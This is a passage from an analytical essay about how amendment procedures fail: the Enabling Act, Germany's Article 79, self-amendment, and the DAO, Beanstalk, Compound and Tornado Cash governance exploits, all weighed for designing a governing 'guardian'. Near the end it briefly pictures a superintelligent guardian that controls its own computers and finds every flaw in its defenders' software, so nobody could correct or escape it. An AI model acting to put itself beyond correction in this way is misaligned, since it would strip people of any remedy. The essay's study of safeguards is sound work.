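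Flexible constitutions lasted much longer. Elkins and colleagues estimated how easy each constitution was to amend and controlled for wars, coups, wealth and other influences. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 per cent for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend.

Their explanation starts with a president who wants something the constitution forbids, such as another term. He can amend the constitution or get rid of it. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred Getúlio Vargas from re-election, and in 1937 he declared it void and issued a new one. In the 1990s and 2000s, presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia won amendments that let them run again, and their constitutions survived.

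So a constitution can survive because it gave an ambitious president what he wanted. This counts as endurance in the data, but in a Friendly Transition it might be subversion through the correction channel. The 70 per cent figure is good evidence that people break rules they cannot change, but we can learn little from it about whether a flexible procedure keeps out the people it should.

Ginsburg and Melton also found, in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), that a country's habits of amendment predict constitutional change better than its amendment rule does. This is a problem for designers of a new order, who could copy Norway's amendment rule but would still lack the habits Norway has developed over two centuries.

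### The Enabling Act

The best-known hostile amendment passed by a wide margin. In March 1933 Adolf Hitler was chancellor of Germany, and his government had a majority in the Reichstag, but he wanted the power to make laws without parliament. This required changing the Weimar constitution, so he needed two-thirds of the votes, with at least two-thirds of the members present.

Hitler's government first reduced the opposition by using an emergency decree, issued the day after the Reichstag fire, to cancel the seats of all 81 Communists. It also kept 26 of the 120 Social Democrats away and placed stormtroopers and SS men in the chamber to frighten the rest, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Enabling Act*. Even without the Communists, Hitler was 31 votes short, as German History in Documents and Images' *The Enabling Act (March 24, 1933)* reports. He got them from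 the Catholic Centre Party, partly through promises, most of which he broke, to respect basic rights, the churches and the main institutions of the state.

The act passed by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats against. The Bundestag's *23. März 1933* (2008), a note by the German parliament's research service, points out that Hitler would have had a two-thirds majority even if the Communists had voted. He would still have had it if the 26 missing Social Democrats had voted too, since 444 out of 645 is 68.8 per cent. Hitler's decisive step was therefore winning over the remaining members with threats and lies. A higher threshold would have helped only if enough of them had been willing to vote against the act. Scholars still dispute whether the vote met the constitution's requirements.

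The act had its own safeguards. It was to expire on 1 April 1937, or earlier if another government took office, and it barred the government from interfering with the Reichstag or the Reichsrat, the chamber that represented the German states. The government abolished the Reichsrat in 1934 anyway. By then the Nazis were the only legal party, and their Reichstag extended the act in 1937 and 1939. Hitler made it permanent by decree in 1943, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Adolf Hitler at the Lectern in the Kroll Opera House*.

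The expiry date also made the act look familiar. German legislatures had passed eleven earlier enabling acts since 1914, mostly to deal with war or economic crisis, and two in 1923 had won majorities large enough to amend the constitution. The Bundestag's *Ermächtigungsgesetze von 1914 bis 1933 und die SPD* (2014) quotes a legal scholar who thinks the Nazis chose a four-year limit to suggest a false resemblance to those acts. Such a limit is normally intended as a safeguard, but it helped pass a grant of power that proved permanent.

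Judges could have objected, but most considered the new government legitimate, and the highest court accepted the vote without asking about the missing members. The act stayed in force until the Allies repealed it in September 1945, after conquering Germany.

### Clauses that nobody may amend

West Germany's founders set the rules for amending their 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, in Article 79. In the English text on Legislationline, its first paragraph allows amendments only by a law that expressly changes the constitution's wording. The Enabling Act had let the government make laws that contradicted the earlier constitution without changing its text. The second paragraph of Article 79 requires approval by two-thirds of all Bundestag members, not just those present, and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the states.

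The third paragraph puts some matters beyond any majority. No amendment may affect the division of the country into states, their basic role in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. Almost everything else remains open to change. This is a form of selective stability, and the Federal Constitutional Court can enforce it by striking down an amendment. (Norway had the idea earlier. Its 1814 constitution forbids amendments that would alter its "spirit", which leaves judges much more to interpret.)

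The Basic Law also slows some amendments down. When the federal government proposes one, the Bundesrat has nine weeks to comment before the bill reaches the Bundestag. That period does not apply to bills introduced from the floor of the Bundestag. The Enabling Act was introduced from the floor of the Reichstag, where two parties submitted a text identical to the cabinet's on 21 March. The Reichstag passed it two days later.

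A court's veto helps only if attackers can neither avoid the court nor capture it. Landau (2013), in *Abusive Constitutionalism*, studied leaders who use constitutional change to entrench themselves and weaken democracy. He found that the standard defences are either hard to use against them or easy to avoid. Leaders can get around a protected clause by replacing the whole constitution. When opponents in the legislature blocked the ordinary amendment route, Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela oversaw new constitutions that let them stay in office longer. Fidesz, the governing party in Hungary, used its majority to replace the constitution in 2011.

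The other way is through the judges. *Abusive Judicial Review* (Landau and Dixon, 2020) describes courts that removed presidential term limits, banned opposition parties and repressed opposition-controlled legislatures. In such cases a captured court is worse than no court, because it can rewrite a protected clause by interpretation, without a vote.

Suppose the founders of a new order protect the virus ban in the German way, by letting a panel of judges reject any amendment that would make a plague easier to build. The man who wants a plague then has to capture the judges as well as seven keyholders. But the doctors have to satisfy the judges too, and if the founders wrote the protected principle as carelessly as the ban, no majority can pass the amendment the doctors need.

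### Whether a rule can amend itself

An attacker might also try to remove the protection first. Article 79(3) does not list itself among the things that nobody may change. Read literally, it would let a two-thirds majority in each house delete it and then abolish democracy. Most German constitutional lawyers think it implicitly protects itself.

Suppose seven of nine keyholders sign an amendment that makes five signatures enough in future. The new rule gets its authority from the old one, but the two contradict each other. The Danish jurist Alf Ross argued that this is logically impossible, because no valid argument can have a conclusion that contradicts its premise. The philosopher Peter Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, agrees that the rules contradict each other but denies that this matters to the law. By his count, 47 of the 50 American states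 have used an amendment procedure to change that same procedure, and the courts have not objected to the paradox.

Suber argues that a law is valid when officials and citizens treat it as valid. He concludes that the law can tolerate paradox but not rules that can never be changed.

New Mexico shows how far this tolerance can go. One section of its constitution says that only a special convention may change the main amendment procedure. In 1964 the state used the ordinary procedure to limit the legislature, in even-numbered years, to a list of subjects that did not include constitutional amendments. *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself* recounts that the attorney general ruled that this had changed the main procedure, though there had been no convention. His successor disagreed. In 1970 the successor also advised that voters could repeal the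 section requiring a convention without holding one. The legislature proposed eight amendments that year, even though it was an even-numbered year, and he doubted that any court would cancel them once the people had ratified them.

People can get by this way because they share a rough idea of what the rules are for. A guardian that followed its written rules exactly would do whatever the text implied, including anything its founders had overlooked. The founders would therefore have to decide beforehand whether each protected rule also protects itself, which is the original dilemma on a smaller scale. If a rule does not protect itself, an enemy with seven signatures can remove it in two steps, but if it does, any mistake in it is permanent.

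### Code that nobody can change

Blockchain systems come close to this kind of literal guardian. A blockchain is a record that thousands of computers keep jointly, so none can alter it alone. On Ethereum and similar networks, the record also stores programs called smart contracts, which hold and pay out money automatically. By default, not even the author can edit a smart contract after its release.

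Making a blockchain program unchangeable protects users from a dishonest author but leaves them stuck with any mistakes in it. In November 2017, for example, hundreds of digital wallets made by the company Parity relied on a single shared program. Parity had left it without an owner, and a stranger made himself its owner and then deleted it. The wallets couldn't switch to another program, so their users lost access to about 514,000 ether, the currency of Ethereum. The ether was worth more than $150 million at the time.

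Developers who want to fix mistakes later usually split the system in two. One contract holds the money and looks up its instructions in another, and whoever controls the link between them can substitute new instructions. The controller may be the developer, a group of keyholders, or everyone who owns the system's voting tokens. This design allows repairs, but it also means that whoever gains control of the link can take all the users' money.

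### The DAO

The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum whose members voted on what to finance, was the most famous attempt to govern money by code alone. Its terms gave the code priority over any description of it. By late May 2016 it had raised ether worth about $150 million.

On 17 June an attacker began to drain the fund. When a member withdrew money, the fund's program sent the payment before it reduced the member's balance. The attacker wrote a program that requested another withdrawal each time it received a payment, so the fund kept paying out before it updated the balance. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million, without capturing any voters or amending any rule. Some people argued that this wasn't theft, because the code was the contract and it allowed the withdrawals.

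The fund's own rules gave Ethereum's developers time to rescue the investors' money. The ether had gone into an offshoot of the fund, and nobody could withdraw it for about four weeks. In that time the developers wrote a new version of the network's software, which moved the ether to a contract where investors could claim refunds. Most of the network adopted the new version on 20 July.

Opponents thought the reversal defeated the purpose of a blockchain. If a majority could reverse one transaction because it disliked the result, it could reverse others, perhaps under pressure from a government. Some opponents kept running the old software, on which the attacker kept the ether, and that network still exists as Ethereum Classic. Supporters replied that nobody had to join the new version, and that a community need not let a thief keep a fortune because of a programming error.

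Both sides had a point, and the episode fits Suber's account of law well. The code was unchangeable only as long as enough people chose to run the network that enforced it. But users could not rely on a rescue. When Parity's users asked for a similar change in 2018, holders of ether voted against it, and the users' money is still frozen.

### Borrowed votes

Beanstalk, a project on Ethereum that issued its own currency, let its depositors change the code by vote. An ordinary proposal took about a week. In an emergency, two-thirds of the votes could pass a proposal after one day.

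On 16 April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal to send himself the reserves of Beanstalk, a blockchain system, and another to donate $250,000 to Ukraine. A day later he took out "flash loans" worth about $1 billion. A flash loan needs no security, because the borrower must repay it within the same transaction or the whole transaction is cancelled. In one transaction, he borrowed the money, deposited it to get more than two-thirds of the votes, passed his proposal, emptied the reserves and repaid the lenders. Beanstalk lost about $182 million. The attacker kept roughly $76 million, since much of the rest had been in Beanstalk's own currency, which became almost worthless.

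Every step followed the rules. The threshold failed because anyone could get votes temporarily with borrowed money. If honest depositors hold *S* votes, a newcomer who wants to control a share *t* of the total must deposit enough to get *S* × *t*/(1 − *t*) votes. That is twice the honest depositors' votes for a two-thirds share and nine times their votes for nine-tenths. Raising the threshold makes the attack more expensive, but not by much if the attacker can borrow a billion dollars for a few seconds at very little cost.

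The delay failed because it came too early. Depositors had a day to study the proposal while it had hardly any support and looked harmless. Once the attacker had the votes, the change took effect immediately, so nobody could react. A day's wait after the vote would have given everyone time to see that a stranger had suddenly acquired two-thirds of the votes. Many systems now also count only the votes that people held before voting began, so a loan that lasts for one transaction is useless.

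### When the delay protects the mistake

A delay after the vote can also keep a bad rule in place. In September 2021, Compound, a lending system on Ethereum, adopted an update with an error that caused it to give some users far too many of its tokens. About 280,000 tokens were at risk, worth roughly $90 million. The developers found the error quickly, but any change to the code had to go through a process of about seven days. Compound had keyholders who could pause some functions in an emergency, but they could not pause the distribution of tokens.

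The kind of waiting period that would have stopped Beanstalk's attacker here delayed the correction of an honest mistake, and more tokens became available to the wrong users in the meantime. Some people returned what they had received, but the system could not force them to.

Wider emergency powers would have helped Compound. But if keyholders can install new code without waiting, an enemy who gains control of them can change the system without winning a vote. It is safer to let keyholders only cancel a pending change or pause the system briefly.

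A delay is also useless if people examine the wrong thing. In May 2023, voters at Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency comes from, approved a proposal that its author described as similar to an earlier, harmless one. The new proposal contained a hidden function that let him replace the approved program with a different one at the same address. The replacement gave him about 1.2 million votes, while everyone else together had about 700,000. A proof about a guardian's software could rule out this kind of switch.

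### What the cases have in common

| Case | Approval needed | Delay | Possible veto | Outside remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enabling Act, 1933 | Two-thirds of votes, with two-thirds of members present | Two days from bill to vote | Courts, which accepted the act | Allied conquest, after 12 years |
| Norway's constitution | Two-thirds of a later parliament | A general election | Voters, by electing different members | Not needed against an amendment |
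| Basic Law, Article 79 | Two-thirds of both houses | Nine weeks for comment on government bills | Constitutional Court | Not needed so far |
| The DAO, 2016 | None, because the attacker used a bug | About four weeks before withdrawal | None | New network software |
| Beanstalk, 2022 | Two-thirds of votes | One day before the vote, none after it | None in time | None that recovered the money |
| Compound, 2021 | A majority of votes cast | About seven days | Keyholders, but not for this function | Some users returned tokens |

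In both hostile votes in the table, the attacker reached two-thirds, Hitler with threats and false promises and Beanstalk's attacker with borrowed money. Their success suggests that the size of the threshold matters less than how hard it is to obtain each vote dishonestly. It doesn't prove that thresholds are useless, since nobody can list the attacks that a threshold discouraged.

A delay helped the defenders when someone was free to act during it. The DAO's investors had four weeks and a community of programmers who could act for them. Germans had four years before the Enabling Act was due to expire, but they could not use that time to prevent its renewal, because by 1937 the government had banned every party that might have opposed it.

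The worst failures needed a remedy from outside. Foreign armies ended the Enabling Act, and a blockchain's users switched to different software to rescue a fund that ran on it. A guardian that governed the world would face no foreign armies, and if it controlled its own computers, nobody could rescue people from it by switching software.

All these attackers were human. Hitler needed thousands of men to frighten a parliament, and he still had to bargain with the Centre Party. The DAO's attacker found one mistake in one program, but a superintelligence might find every mistake in every program the defenders used. The record also covers only about two centuries, so it doesn't show how a procedure would do over a million years.

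The failed systems also had successors. West Germans wrote Article 79 four years after the dictatorship fell, because they had seen what the Weimar procedure allowed. Beanstalk reopened within four months, having replaced the vote that had ruined it with a group of keyholders. Germany got its second attempt after tens of millions of people had died, and the founders of a guardian might not get one.

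A guardian might do better than any of these institutions at enforcing limits that people in power would rather ignore. When Hitler's government abolished the Reichsrat, it broke the terms of the Enabling Act, and no German institution stopped it. A guardian could have refused to carry out the order. But a judge or a soldier can also refuse an order that is legal but plainly monstrous, whereas Beanstalk's software only checked that the attacker had enough votes before sending him the money.
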